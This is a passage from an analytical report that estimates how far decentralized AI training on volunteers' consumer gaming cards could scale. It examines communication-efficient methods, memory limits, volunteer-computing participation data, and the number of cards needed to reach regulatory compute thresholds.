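Nodes can also shrink each update. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits instead of 32, and later methods use 4 or 2. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. With error feedback, a node saves whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next update, so small changes eventually get sent.

Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin and colleagues describe, combined all three with an H of 30. Its software divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest in each, using 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position:

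64 × (2 + 12) bits ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter.

The compressed update is 146 times smaller than an uncompressed one, which uses 32 bits per parameter. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the compressed update is about 2 GB, which a 60 Mbps connection could upload in four and a half minutes. Without compression, the upload would take almost 11 hours.

The paper reports that synchronizing took only 70 seconds per round on connections limited to 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads. That is too short for those limits. A 2 GB upload takes over two minutes at 110 Mbps, and each participant also downloads the updates of up to 19 others, about 37 GB in total, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mbps. The times Lidin and colleagues give for a smaller 8-billion-parameter test are also too short. Both would make sense if the limits were really in megabytes per second, but they would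 then be eight times as high and well beyond most home connections. The 70-second figure is therefore weak evidence about what a home connection can do.

The downloads would also become a problem in a larger run, because each participant fetches everyone else's update. With 10,000 participants, that would be about 20 TB per round. A server would have to average the updates first and send out a single result.

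Training loses speed during computation as well as communication. Lidin and colleagues report that chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, which they call "compute utilization." Utilization usually means the share of the chips' rated speed that is achieved. Each participant had at least eight B200s and processed about 11.8 million tokens per 20-minute round. At six operations per parameter per token, this is about 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 21 percent of the rated 16-bit speed of eight B200s. Including synchronization time, utilization was about 20 percent, well below the 50 percent assumed for a data center.

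### Streaming DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo, by Douillard and colleagues, changes DiLoCo in three ways. The nodes synchronize a few layers at a time instead of the whole model at once, which lowers the peak load on the connection. They keep training while the data is in transit. They also send each number in 4 bits. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model and 25 billion tokens, the nodes exchanged 1.1 TB, compared with 441 TB for ordinary training, and produced a model that was about as good.

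The researchers also simulated how fast a connection each method needs to keep the nodes computing 80 percent of the time. For a 10-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needs 222 gigabits per second, DiLoCo 7.5 and Streaming DiLoCo 0.9. Even the lowest figure is 15 times the upload speed of a typical home. However, the simulated nodes finish a training step in 0.8 seconds. A gaming card is slower, so it would have longer to send each update and would need less bandwidth.

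Training while the data is in transit seems to help less on slow connections. Douillard and colleagues advise letting an update arrive at most five steps late, because longer delays saved little more time in their simulation. The loss of quality was negligible up to ten steps, but a home connection may take far longer to deliver an update. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that this overlap barely improved utilization at low bandwidth. In its tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training became unstable and failed after 500 to 900 steps when the nodes overlapped communication with training but still synchronized the whole model at once, so synchronizing in pieces apparently keeps the method stable.

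Gaming cards also run at very different speeds, and the original DiLoCo requires every node to wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects updates from whichever nodes are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to nodes that have processed more data.

In their test, the slowest group of chips was 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added 10 percent variation on top. The nodes never had to stop, and the model scored about as well as one trained with waiting (55.3 against 54.4 on text, and 37.0 against 37.6 on images). Without the brief wait for other nodes, the image score fell to 25.7. The fastest gaming card with matrix units in Valve's list is more than ten times as fast as the slowest, so the test is weak evidence of how well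 the method would handle such cards.

### Why DiLoCo excludes most gaming cards

All these versions of DiLoCo reduce what the nodes send, but every node still has to hold and train a complete copy of the model. DiLoCo needs more memory than ordinary training because each node also stores the last shared parameters and the momentum of the shared update. Douillard and colleagues put the increase at 66 percent, excluding gradients. With gradients included, the total rises from 16 to 24 bytes per parameter, which lowers the limit for a 12 GB card to 500 million parameters. Streaming DiLoCo needs only a few layers' worth of the extra data at a time, so it can keep most of it in main memory, but that only brings the requirement back to about 16 bytes per parameter.

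Large runs get around the memory limit by using nodes made of several chips with fast links between them. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs 1,152 GB. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB, which helps explain why Covenant-72B asked its participants for at least eight. The same model would need 96 RTX 5070s, and even a 10-billion-parameter model would need 14, so a volunteer's gaming PC could not have served as a node in either INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B.

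Epoch AI's argument that internet training can grow much further is also mainly about communication. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, and that streaming would double this to 16 times. Since a larger model also needs more data, the two gains together would allow 256 times as much training compute, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But each copy of that model would need about 2,560 GB of memory, so each node would have to be a pair of eight-B200 servers, or more than 200 gaming cards with fast links between them.

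### Splitting the model between cards

The alternative is to give each card only part of the model. In pipeline parallelism, the first card holds the first few layers, the second holds the next few, and so on. Each card sends activations to the next one during the forward pass and gradients back to the previous one during the backward pass.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) adapted this to slow and unreliable machines. Several machines hold each part of the model, so a machine can send its results to any machine that holds the next part. Faster machines receive more work. If one disconnects, the others take over its share, and machines can switch to a part of the model that has fallen behind.

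The researchers argue that this becomes more efficient as models grow. In their simplified model, each card multiplies two grids of n × n numbers and sends on a grid of the same size. The number of operations grows in proportion to n³, but the amount of data to send grows only in proportion to n², a relationship they call the square-cube law. Doubling n means eight times as much computation but only four times as much communication, so the connection has twice as long to deliver each number.

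The method was tested on a language model with 1 billion parameters, which reused its layers to do as much computation as a model with about 13 billion. Training ran on rented T4s, low-power data-center GPUs with 16 GB of memory, over connections slower than 200 Mbps. The T4 is closer to a gaming card than to an H100 in both speed and memory, so this is some of the best evidence that similar consumer hardware could train such a model.

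A worked example shows how far a home connection falls short. An 8-billion-parameter model with the shape of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide. Two layers have about 0.5 billion parameters and need 8 GB for training, so they fit on an RTX 5070, and 16 such cards can hold the whole model. For each token, a card in the middle of the pipeline uploads 4,096 activations and 4,096 gradients. At 16 bits each, a 60 Mbps connection can handle

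60 × 10^6 bits/s ÷ (2 × 4,096 × 16 bits) ≈ 460 tokens per second.

At 50 percent utilization the card could process about 10,000 tokens per second, so it would be idle more than 95 percent of the time.

Pluralis Research, a company that develops internet training, reduces this traffic with Protocol Models, which restrict the activations of each layer to a small set of possible directions, so a card can send them as far fewer numbers. Epoch AI reports a reduction of up to 100 times. In the example, the connection could then carry 46,000 tokens per second, and the card's speed would become the limit. Epoch AI also reports that Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers.

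The square-cube law assumes that each card's share of the model grows with the model, but a gaming card's memory is fixed. One layer of Covenant-72B has almost 0.9 billion parameters and needs about 14 GB for training. That is too much for a 12 GB card and leaves a 16 GB card almost no room for activations. Splitting a single layer between cards is much harder because they have to communicate within the layer. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that at 500 Mbps such splitting only becomes practical for layers more than 65,536 units wide, and Covenant-72B's layers are 8,192 units wide.

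Moving the optimizer's data to main memory would reduce the layer's memory use on the card to about 3.5 GB, so training a 72-billion-parameter model across about 80 gaming PCs is theoretically possible. Each token would have to pass through all 80 homes and back, and the run would depend on keeping a PC available for every part of the model.

### How much extra computation distributed training needs

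Training many copies of a model separately and averaging them occasionally can give a slightly worse result than ordinary training. The distributed-training penalty is the extra computation needed to make up for this. It doesn't include any time the chips spend waiting.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies (replicas), using the same total amount of data for each model size. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss (the model's error in predicting text it hadn't seen) was 2.317 with one replica and 2.351 with eight.

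Epoch AI converts the difference between one and eight replicas into a 1.5-fold loss of training compute. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results gives a similar answer. For N parameters and M replicas,

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116.

To keep the loss the same as M rises, N has to grow in proportion to M^0.118. The amount of data grows in proportion to N, so the computation grows as N^2, or M^0.236. Training with eight replicas therefore takes 1.6 times as much computation as training with one.

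Epoch AI extends its figure to 10,000 nodes by assuming that every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the computation needed by 1.5. On that assumption, 10,000 nodes need about 6 times as much computation as a single data center. The fitted formula gives nearly 9 times. Epoch AI calls its own estimate naive, and there are several reasons not to rely on it.

The most obvious problem is that the experiments stop at eight replicas, and 10,000 is 1,250 times as many. A different formula, in which the number of replicas changes the exponent on N, better predicted the results for the 2.4-billion-parameter models. But at 10,000 replicas, it would almost certainly make the nonsensical prediction that larger models do worse than smaller ones. Data from at most eight replicas can't show which formula to use for thousands.

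The penalty also depends on model size. By the same conversion, the penalty for going from one to eight replicas is a factor of 1.9 for a 90-million-parameter model but only 1.3 for a 2.4-billion-parameter one. DiLoCo with one replica did slightly better than ordinary training, so the larger model's penalty falls to 1.2 when ordinary training is the baseline.

The penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. With four replicas, the loss was 0.26 percent higher than in ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. (The paper prints 0.18 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model, but its own loss values give 0.27.) The researchers predicted the settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them, which may have hidden some improvement.

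Google's newer results are more encouraging. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, training across eight nodes matched ordinary training on ability tests at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. These tests are less sensitive than loss, so they could miss a small penalty. Still, a penalty of 1.5 at eight nodes now looks too high for models of this size.

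The penalty for thousands of nodes could be larger than 6 for other reasons too. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size, meaning the amount of data all replicas together process per step, grows only as about the cube root of the number of replicas. Going from 8 replicas to 10,000 would increase the best total batch about 11 times, so each replica's share would shrink by a factor of about 110. With enough replicas, each would have less than one piece of text per step. The experiments also synchronized every 30 steps on identical chips. Home PCs would probably have to synchronize less often and compress more heavily, and both tend to make the model somewhat worse.

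Finally, one replica of the model can span several nodes. If each replica is split across 16 gaming cards, 10,000 cards make only 625 replicas, and Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of about 3.5 instead of 6. For a run on thousands of cards, a penalty anywhere from 2 to 10 seems defensible.

### Generating attempts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the main training run to improve a model's reasoning, suits scattered machines much better. As with the AI PCs above, machines that generate attempts need only run the model. They don't exchange gradients, and if one disconnects, the project loses only the attempts it was working on.

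The machines send very little data. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is around 40 KB of text, which takes a few milliseconds to upload at 60 Mbps. Downloading the model is the slow part, because it changes after every training step. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines can keep using a version that is a few steps old (often two to five, according to Epoch AI) while the new one downloads.

INTELLECT-2, another Prime Intellect project, is the largest run of this kind that Epoch AI had found by late 2025. It used attempts from more than 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The project discarded any group of attempts that all received the same score, since the model can't learn from them. It therefore had to produce more attempts, so the machines generating them used four times as much compute as the training nodes. About 80 percent of the run's computation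 could thus take place on machines that did no training.

Memory remains a problem even here. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB, which would take 17 minutes to download over a 500 Mbps connection. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes 16 GB, which fits comfortably on a 24 GB card but leaves no room on a 16 GB card. Less precise copies also produce slightly different text than the model being trained would, which could make their attempts less useful. Smaller models would fit on many more cards.

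Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model that someone has already trained. INTELLECT-2 started from one that Alibaba had trained. A group with only gaming cards could improve a published model this way, but it couldn't train a new large model from scratch this way.

### What the real runs used

The table lists the main public runs and experiments. Where a source doesn't give a FLOP total, the figure in the table is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

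| Run | Parameters | Training FLOP | Hardware | Gaming cards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWARM experiment (2023) | 1 billion, shared between layers | Not reported | Rented T4 data-center GPUs | No |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each | No |
| Pluralis, Protocol Model (2025) | 8 billion | Between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 | Not given by Epoch AI | Unconfirmed |
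| Pluralis, volunteer run (2025) | 7.5 billion | Not given by Epoch AI | Volunteers' machines of unspecified type | Unconfirmed |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025), reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | Not given by Epoch AI | More than 800 nodes of unspecified type | Unconfirmed |
| Consilience (2025), first run | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants, GPU type not given by Lidin and colleagues | Unconfirmed |
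| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants at a time, with at least eight B200s each | No |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (April 2026), longest test | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 | Google's own TPUs | No |

Projects described as "decentralized" can still require hardware that people don't have at home. Covenant-72B was open to anyone who could supply eight B200s, which make up a data-center server. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run, with an average of about 17 contributing to each update. Together, those 17 supplied around 135 B200s, equivalent to about 340 H100s, which is well below the capacity of Harvard's Kempner cluster.

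The resulting model was good for its size but not close to the frontier. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 percent, below Llama 2's 84.3 percent. Lidin and colleagues note that the models used different data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distributed training, but it does suggest that distributing the work across around 20 participants doesn't ruin a model's performance.

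The most relevant run for gaming cards is Pluralis's volunteer model, because its method was designed for machines that can't hold the whole model. If most of the volunteers used gaming cards, the run would show that consumer hardware can train a model of several billion parameters over home connections. But at 7.5 billion parameters, the model is about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B. Companies in this field also don't always train over the internet. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, using reinforcement learning on a larger scale than for INTELLECT-2.

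## How many owners could be recruited, and how long do their machines stay?

A very popular cause could probably attract a few hundred thousand gaming cards, or one or two in every thousand now in use. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, holds the record. It peaked at about 280,000 GPUs in the spring of 2020 and later lost nearly all of that computing power. A middle estimate for a training project today is the equivalent of 43,000 cards working around the clock, after subtracting cards with too little memory, hours offline and lost work. Anything from 500 to 800,000 is possible.

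### The Folding@home surge of 2020

Folding@home has run since 2000. Volunteers install a program that downloads a small piece of a simulation (a work unit), computes it and sends back the result. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2020) is an account of the surge from inside the project. The machines work independently and contact the project's servers only at the start and end of a work unit, which takes between tens of minutes and a few days. A slow home connection therefore hardly matters, unlike in ordinary training.

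When Folding@home turned to coronavirus research in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. Shilov's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020) reproduces the project's statistics for March 25, which list 435,563 GPUs and 593,983 ordinary processors (CPUs) with a total speed of 1.55 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Nine in ten of the GPUs were in Windows PCs. Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) reports that the project announced on April 13 that it had reached about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s; the more exact figure is 2.43 × 10^18.

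By October 31, 2025, the project's published speed had fallen to about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1 percent of the peak. If the project still calculated this figure using the same speed per GPU as in 2020, it represented about 7,000 GPUs.

The project estimates its published speeds by multiplying the number of devices of each type by an assumed speed, so the result depends heavily on which devices it counts. Its website counted every machine that had returned work in the last 50 days, including those of people who tried the program once and quit. Zimmerman and colleagues counted only machines that took part within a three-day window, and found a peak of about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores, with a total speed of 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At the website's assumed speeds, 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s would have required about 670,000 GPUs, so probably fewer than half of the "active" GPUs were contributing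 in any three-day period.

Some of the growth may also have come from a change in how the project counted computing power. In *F@H OS Stats*, a thread on the project's forum, a volunteer reported that the format of the statistics page had changed overnight and that the total had risen from 47,344 to 473,938 TFLOP/s. Volunteers can't have increased the pool tenfold in one night, so at least one of those totals must have been wrong or out of date.

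### What 100 days at the peak would amount to

Epoch AI uses Folding@home to estimate how large a decentralized training run could become. At 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 100 days of work would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. This estimate is too high for the hardware of 2020.

The first correction is to use the three-day count. The second is to count native operations, the ones the GPU itself performs, because an estimate for a training run has to use that figure. Folding@home instead reports "x86-equivalent" operations, the number an ordinary PC processor would need for the same calculation. A GPU can do some of these calculations in fewer steps, and Zimmerman and colleagues assume 3.53 x86-equivalent TFLOP/s per GPU but only 1.672 native TFLOP/s.

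| Assumption | FLOP/s | FLOP in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's figure | 2.43 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Only machines active within three days | 1.01 × 10^18 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Native operations | 5.3 × 10^17 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 50 percent utilization | 2.6 × 10^17 | 2.3 × 10^24 |

(Each row adds its correction to the rows above it.)

The last correction may lower the estimate too much, since the assumed speed per GPU is already only a third of the speed of a GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014. If the 2020 pool had stayed at its peak for 100 days, it could thus have performed roughly 2 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or a tenth to a quarter of Epoch AI's figure.

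However, gaming cards have become much faster at the arithmetic used in training. Together, 280,000 of today's average desktop cards would have a rated 16-bit speed of 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 12,300 H100-equivalents. At 20 to 50 percent utilization, they could perform 2 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if they never went offline. Epoch AI's number is therefore reasonable for a pool of the same size today, even though the calculation behind it is flawed.

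### BOINC and the gap between registered and active machines

Most other volunteer projects use BOINC, a free program from the University of California, Berkeley, that distributes scientific work to home computers. Its first large project was SETI@home, which looked for signs of extraterrestrial life.

| Date | Active computers on BOINC | Average speed (10^15 FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2010 | 527,880 | 5.4 |
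| Early 2018 | 858,000 | 22.6 |
| December 2018 | 700,000 | 93 |
| November 2021 | 136,341 | 20.2 |

The 2010 row comes from Guinness World Records' *largest computing grid*. The two 2018 rows come from *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018) and *BOINC* (2019) by Anderson, who led BOINC's development. Both rows show similar numbers of computers, but the speeds differ by a factor of four, which suggests different methods of calculating speed. From either 2018 row, the pool had shrunk by more than 80 percent by late 2021.

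The number of registered machines is a very poor guide to the number that are active. Rosetta@home, a protein project on BOINC, lists about 4.5 million computers that have ever joined and 23,122 that are active, or about one in 200. A new project that announced a million registrations could have only a few thousand active machines.

Participation also fell short of what its organizers expected. In *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, Anderson and Fedak estimated in 2006 that about 1 million of the world's 1 billion PCs, or 0.1 percent, took part in volunteer projects, and they thought the share could grow 10- or 100-fold. By the end of 2018, the 700,000 devices Anderson reported were about 0.035 percent of more than 2 billion PCs.

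Anderson nevertheless put the near-term potential of volunteer computing at hundreds of exaFLOP/s. The estimate starts from 2 billion PCs at 3 TFLOP/s each. Studies suggest that 5 to 10 percent of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and that desktops are available about 60 percent of the time. Multiplying these gives 180 to 360 exaFLOP/s, roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times what the volunteers supplied. One weakness is that the calculation assumes every PC owner has heard of volunteer computing.

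Another cause of the gap, and one that matters more for a training run, is that much of the enrolled hardware does little work. If BOINC's 700,000 devices had an average peak of 3 TFLOP/s, their combined peak was 2,100 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the reported 93 × 10^15 was about 4 percent of that. Many of the GPUs were presumably idle or running programs poorly suited to them.

### How long machines stay and how many hours they run

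The most detailed measurements come from Anderson and Fedak, who studied 331,785 computers that had completed work for SETI@home in the two weeks before February 10, 2006. Of those whose owners gave a location, 74 percent were in homes, 21 percent in workplaces and 5 percent in schools.

On average:

- the BOINC program was running 81 percent of the time, or about 19 hours a day
- the owner's settings allowed it to compute for 84 percent of those hours, which leaves about 16 hours a day
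- the computer was connected to the internet for 83 percent of the time the program was running
- SETI@home received about 90 percent of the processor's time while it was allowed to compute

The connection figure is probably higher today, since some of these owners still used modems. The other figures could easily be lower for gaming cards, because the sample includes only people who had chosen to install the program and whose machines had recently finished work. About 72 percent of users also let the program run while they used the computer. SETI@home then ran mostly on CPUs, at low priority, so owners would hardly notice it, but a training program that filled a graphics card's memory would make a game unplayable. Anderson's later figure of 60 percent, or about 14 hours a day, seems a safer assumption for a desktop PC.

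An average also doesn't show when the machines are online. A PC that is on for 14 hours every day and one that runs for two weeks and then stays off for ten days have nearly the same average, but the first interrupts a training run far more often. Availability probably follows a daily cycle too. About 70 percent of the SETI@home computers were in the United States, Canada and six European countries, so if most owners allowed training only at night, the pool would shrink considerably whenever it was daytime on both sides of the Atlantic.

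Anderson and Fedak found that a computer stayed with SETI@home for an average of 91 days. This is somewhat too low because it leaves out computers that were still active, and because resetting the program made an old computer look like a new one. They note that the size of a stable pool equals the number of new machines per day times their average stay. Keeping 280,000 machines in a pool with a 91-day average stay would therefore take

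280,000 ÷ 91 ≈ 3,100 new machines per day.

A 100-day run would need about 310,000 replacements in addition to the original 280,000. SETI@home's arrivals jumped after publicity events, so an organizer would probably have to keep the project in the news for the whole run.

### What unreliable machines do to a training run

When a Folding@home volunteer leaves, the server can give the unfinished work unit to somebody else. Training is harder to repair because the machines depend on each other's results. If 16 gaming cards each hold one part of a model and each is online 60 percent of the time, the chance that all 16 are online together is

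0.6^16 ≈ 0.0003,

or about two and a half hours a year.

SWARM, the pipeline method described earlier, avoids this by assigning several machines to each part. With ten machines per part, the chance that at least one of the 16 parts has no machine online is about 0.2 percent, assuming that the machines go offline independently. The chance would be higher if the machines followed the same daily cycle, so each part should have machines in several time zones. Ryabinin and colleagues tested SWARM on "preemptible" cloud machines, which cost less because the provider can take them back at any time. This is good evidence that training can continue when machines disappear without warning, though home PCs may come and go in quite different patterns.

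Returning machines also have to download the current version of their part of the model. For a card that holds a sixteenth of an 8-billion-parameter model, that means about 8 GB of parameters and optimizer values. The download takes two minutes at 500 Mbps, but 18 minutes if it comes from another volunteer who uploads at 60 Mbps. For somebody who turns on a PC for three hours in the evening, the slower download would take a tenth of the session.

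*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a test that simulated failures at the rate expected from 1.2 million chips if each broke down once a year on average, or about one every 26 seconds. Groups of chips that recovered rejoined with outdated parameters, but the model still performed as well as one from ordinary training. The system kept 88 percent of its goodput, the share of its capacity that goes into useful training.

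That failure rate is extreme for a data center but ordinary for home computers. About 3,300 PCs that each shut down once a day would produce the same number of interruptions, and a pool of 280,000 would produce 85 times as many. The test also used eight large groups of chips. The result suggests that failures don't have to make the model worse, but it is weak evidence about how much work a home pool would lose.

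The organizer also has to deal with wrong results, since anonymous volunteers may have faulty hardware or send false data on purpose. BOINC normally gives each task to two unrelated computers and compares the results, which halves the pool's capacity. Its adaptive version mostly stops checking computers with a good record, which reduces this loss to almost nothing. Comparing training updates would be harder, because different graphics cards round numbers slightly differently. BOINC handles a similar problem in physical simulations by sending both copies of a task to computers of the same type. Epoch AI expects trust and inconsistent availability to require a lot of engineering, but doesn't expect either to prevent large runs in the end.

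Supporting every type of computer is also a lot of work. SETI@home had two applications, but Anderson counted 86 versions of them for different hardware and software. Volunteers wrote some of these versions.

### Paying owners

Paying owners could attract people who have no interest in the project. Networks such as Salad, Vast.ai and io.net already let owners rent out their hardware. A company's own count of its GPUs deserves more caution than a volunteer project's, because looking large helps the company attract customers and investors. Even Folding@home's total changed tenfold overnight, though the project had no such motive. Comparing a paid network with the volunteer pools would require knowing how many verified cards were online at once, and how many of those were gaming cards rather than data-center chips. Without those figures, the volunteer projects are a better guide to how many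 owners would join.

Electricity sets a minimum for the payment. An RTX 5070 draws up to 250 watts. If electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the card for 14.4 hours a day over 100 days costs its owner

0.25 kW × 1,440 hours × $0.15 = $54,

not counting the rest of the PC. At 30 cents, it costs $108. For 280,000 cards the lower price comes to about $15 million. Anderson points out that a computer's waste heat can replace some heating in cold weather, so the real cost to some owners is lower.

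Sixteen of these cards match one H100 and together draw 4 kilowatts, so their electricity costs 60 cents an hour at the lower price. A network would also have to pay for wear, the owner's trouble and its own expenses. It could still charge less than a data center for the same rated speed, but a buyer would expect a large discount for slow connections and machines that leave the network.

Volunteer computing used to save projects much more money compared with renting machines. Anderson estimated that supplying 10^15 FLOP/s of volunteer computing cost a project about $100,000 a year, compared with $42 million for the same speed from Amazon's cloud. But that comparison uses cloud machines with 50 × 10^9 FLOP/s each. About 17 H100s have the same total speed in 32-bit arithmetic. At an assumed rent of $3 per hour each, they would cost around $450,000 a year, which is less than 5 times Anderson's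 estimate for volunteer computing, down from 420 times.

### Can a volunteer pool stay secret?

A pool of hundreds of thousands of strangers would be very hard to hide, because recruiting them requires publicity. Folding@home announced its milestones on Twitter, and technology sites covered them. In his article, Shilov invited AnandTech readers to join the site's team, which was competing with one from Tom's Hardware. BOINC projects can publish leaderboards and volunteer profiles to keep people interested.

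The technical setup is visible too. Every volunteer's program has to contact the project's server, which must be reachable from the public internet. Folding@home could map its contributors from their IP addresses. According to *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (2010), BOINC projects regularly publish the hardware details of participating computers. A regulator could therefore learn that a pool existed and roughly how large it was, even without a record of who owned each card.

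It would be easier to hide what the pool was doing. BOINC allows projects to distribute programs without publishing their source code, so an organizer could tell volunteers they were helping with medical research. The large downloads and heavy memory use might make some volunteers suspicious, and with several hundred thousand participants, somebody would probably investigate.

A small pool could avoid publicity. In SETI@home, 32 of about 188,000 users had more than 100 computers each, for a total of over 10,500. The top two had 2,987 and 1,783. An organizer who knew a few dozen such people could assemble thousands of machines through private messages. Those people would most likely be administrators at universities or companies, and their employers might notice higher electricity bills.

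### From cards owned to cards at work

The table combines these figures with the earlier estimate of desktop cards.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop cards in use | 120 million | 200 million | 300 million |
| With enough memory | 12 million (10%) | 84 million (42%) | 144 million (48%) |
| Enrolled | 3,600 (0.03%) | 118,000 (0.14%) | 1.4 million (1%) |
| Online at a given hour | 1,200 (33%) | 71,000 (60%) | 980,000 (68%) |
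| Doing useful work | 500 (41%) | 43,000 (60%) | 800,000 (82%) |
| Rated speed in H100-equivalents | 60 | 3,000 | 55,000 |

(Each percentage is a share of the row above.)

The low case counts only models that always have 16 GB of memory. The high case counts any model with at least 10 GB, plus all cards of the models sold in both 8 GB and 16 GB versions. The middle case counts half of those cards.

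The low case uses an enrollment rate close to BOINC's share of the world's PCs in 2018. The middle case uses Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs divided by the number of desktop cards today. The high case uses 1 percent, which is far above what any project has achieved but is the lower end of what Anderson and Fedak thought volunteer computing might reach.

The low case for hours online assumes that owners allow training for eight hours a night. The middle case uses Anderson's 60 percent, and the high case uses the share of time that SETI@home computers were running and allowed to compute. For useful work, the high case uses the 82 percent of time that INTELLECT-1's nodes spent computing. The low case is half that because it assumes all work is done twice as a check, and the middle case is a guess between the two.

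Enrollment is the most important unknown because it varies by a factor of 33 between the low and high cases, while hours online and useful work each vary by a factor of two. The full range is too wide, since the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The middle case may be somewhat low, because Anderson describes volunteers' machines as mainly modern and high-end. If every enrolled card had enough memory, the number working would more than double.

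The middle case, 3,000 H100-equivalents, has about three times the rated speed of Harvard's Kempner cluster. It assumes that an AI project would be as popular as coronavirus research was in the first months of the pandemic. Folding@home had roughly 7,000 GPUs in 2025, which suggests that a project without an emergency would end up much closer to the low case.

### Epoch AI's growth forecast

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but were unlikely to catch up with frontier training this decade. The lower figure is based on Folding@home's peak speed and the upper on Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of hardware. It also considered idle AI chips, out of a world total of 15.7 million H100-equivalents, but thought no project could gather most of them.

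Epoch AI puts Templar, the largest active network, at an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which seems about ten times too high. Templar is the network behind Covenant-72B, and twenty participants with eight B200s each have a combined rated 16-bit speed of only 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 8 × 10^16 at that run's utilization of about 20 percent. Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s is about 30 times this lower figure, which matches Epoch AI's Folding@home comparison, but less than three times Epoch AI's own figure for Templar. The lower figure also widens the gap between Templar and a frontier data center from Epoch AI's factor of 300 to about 3,600.

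Bitcoin is a weaker guide to what gaming cards could do. It shows that people will buy a lot of hardware if a network reliably pays them, but its miners use specialized chips that can't train AI models, and some of the largest are public companies. A training network that grew the same way would consist mostly of new, purpose-built sites. The idle AI chips are also in data centers, so only Folding@home provides much evidence about household machines.

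Epoch AI finds that decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and that decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. It estimates that larger networks and longer runs could allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training compute, enough to sustain the current pace for 3 to 6 years. At 20-fold a year, however, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Growth at that rate would reach even the Bitcoin-sized limit long before decentralized training caught up.

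Recent runs have grown more slowly than that. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 2024, and Covenant-72B used eight times as much in a run published in March 2026. The two were at least 14 months apart, so growth of 20-fold a year would have meant a more than 30-fold increase. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect decentralized training to catch up sooner than Epoch AI predicts.

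Epoch AI adds that frontier companies have little reason to train over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centers. That leaves smaller companies and volunteers, who could train models large enough for regulators to care about even while remaining far behind the frontier.

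## How many consumer cards would reach a regulatory threshold?

About 43,000 RTX 4090s, each online 60 percent of the time, could reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Matching the quality of a model that a data center trains with 10^25 FLOP would take roughly six times as many cards, or 260,000. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 200 million desktop cards in use. But 260,000 is more than twice the 118,000 cards enrolled in the middle recruitment case, most of which would be slower than an RTX 4090.

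### The formula

cards needed = threshold FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP/s × utilization × share of time online × run length in seconds) × distributed-training penalty

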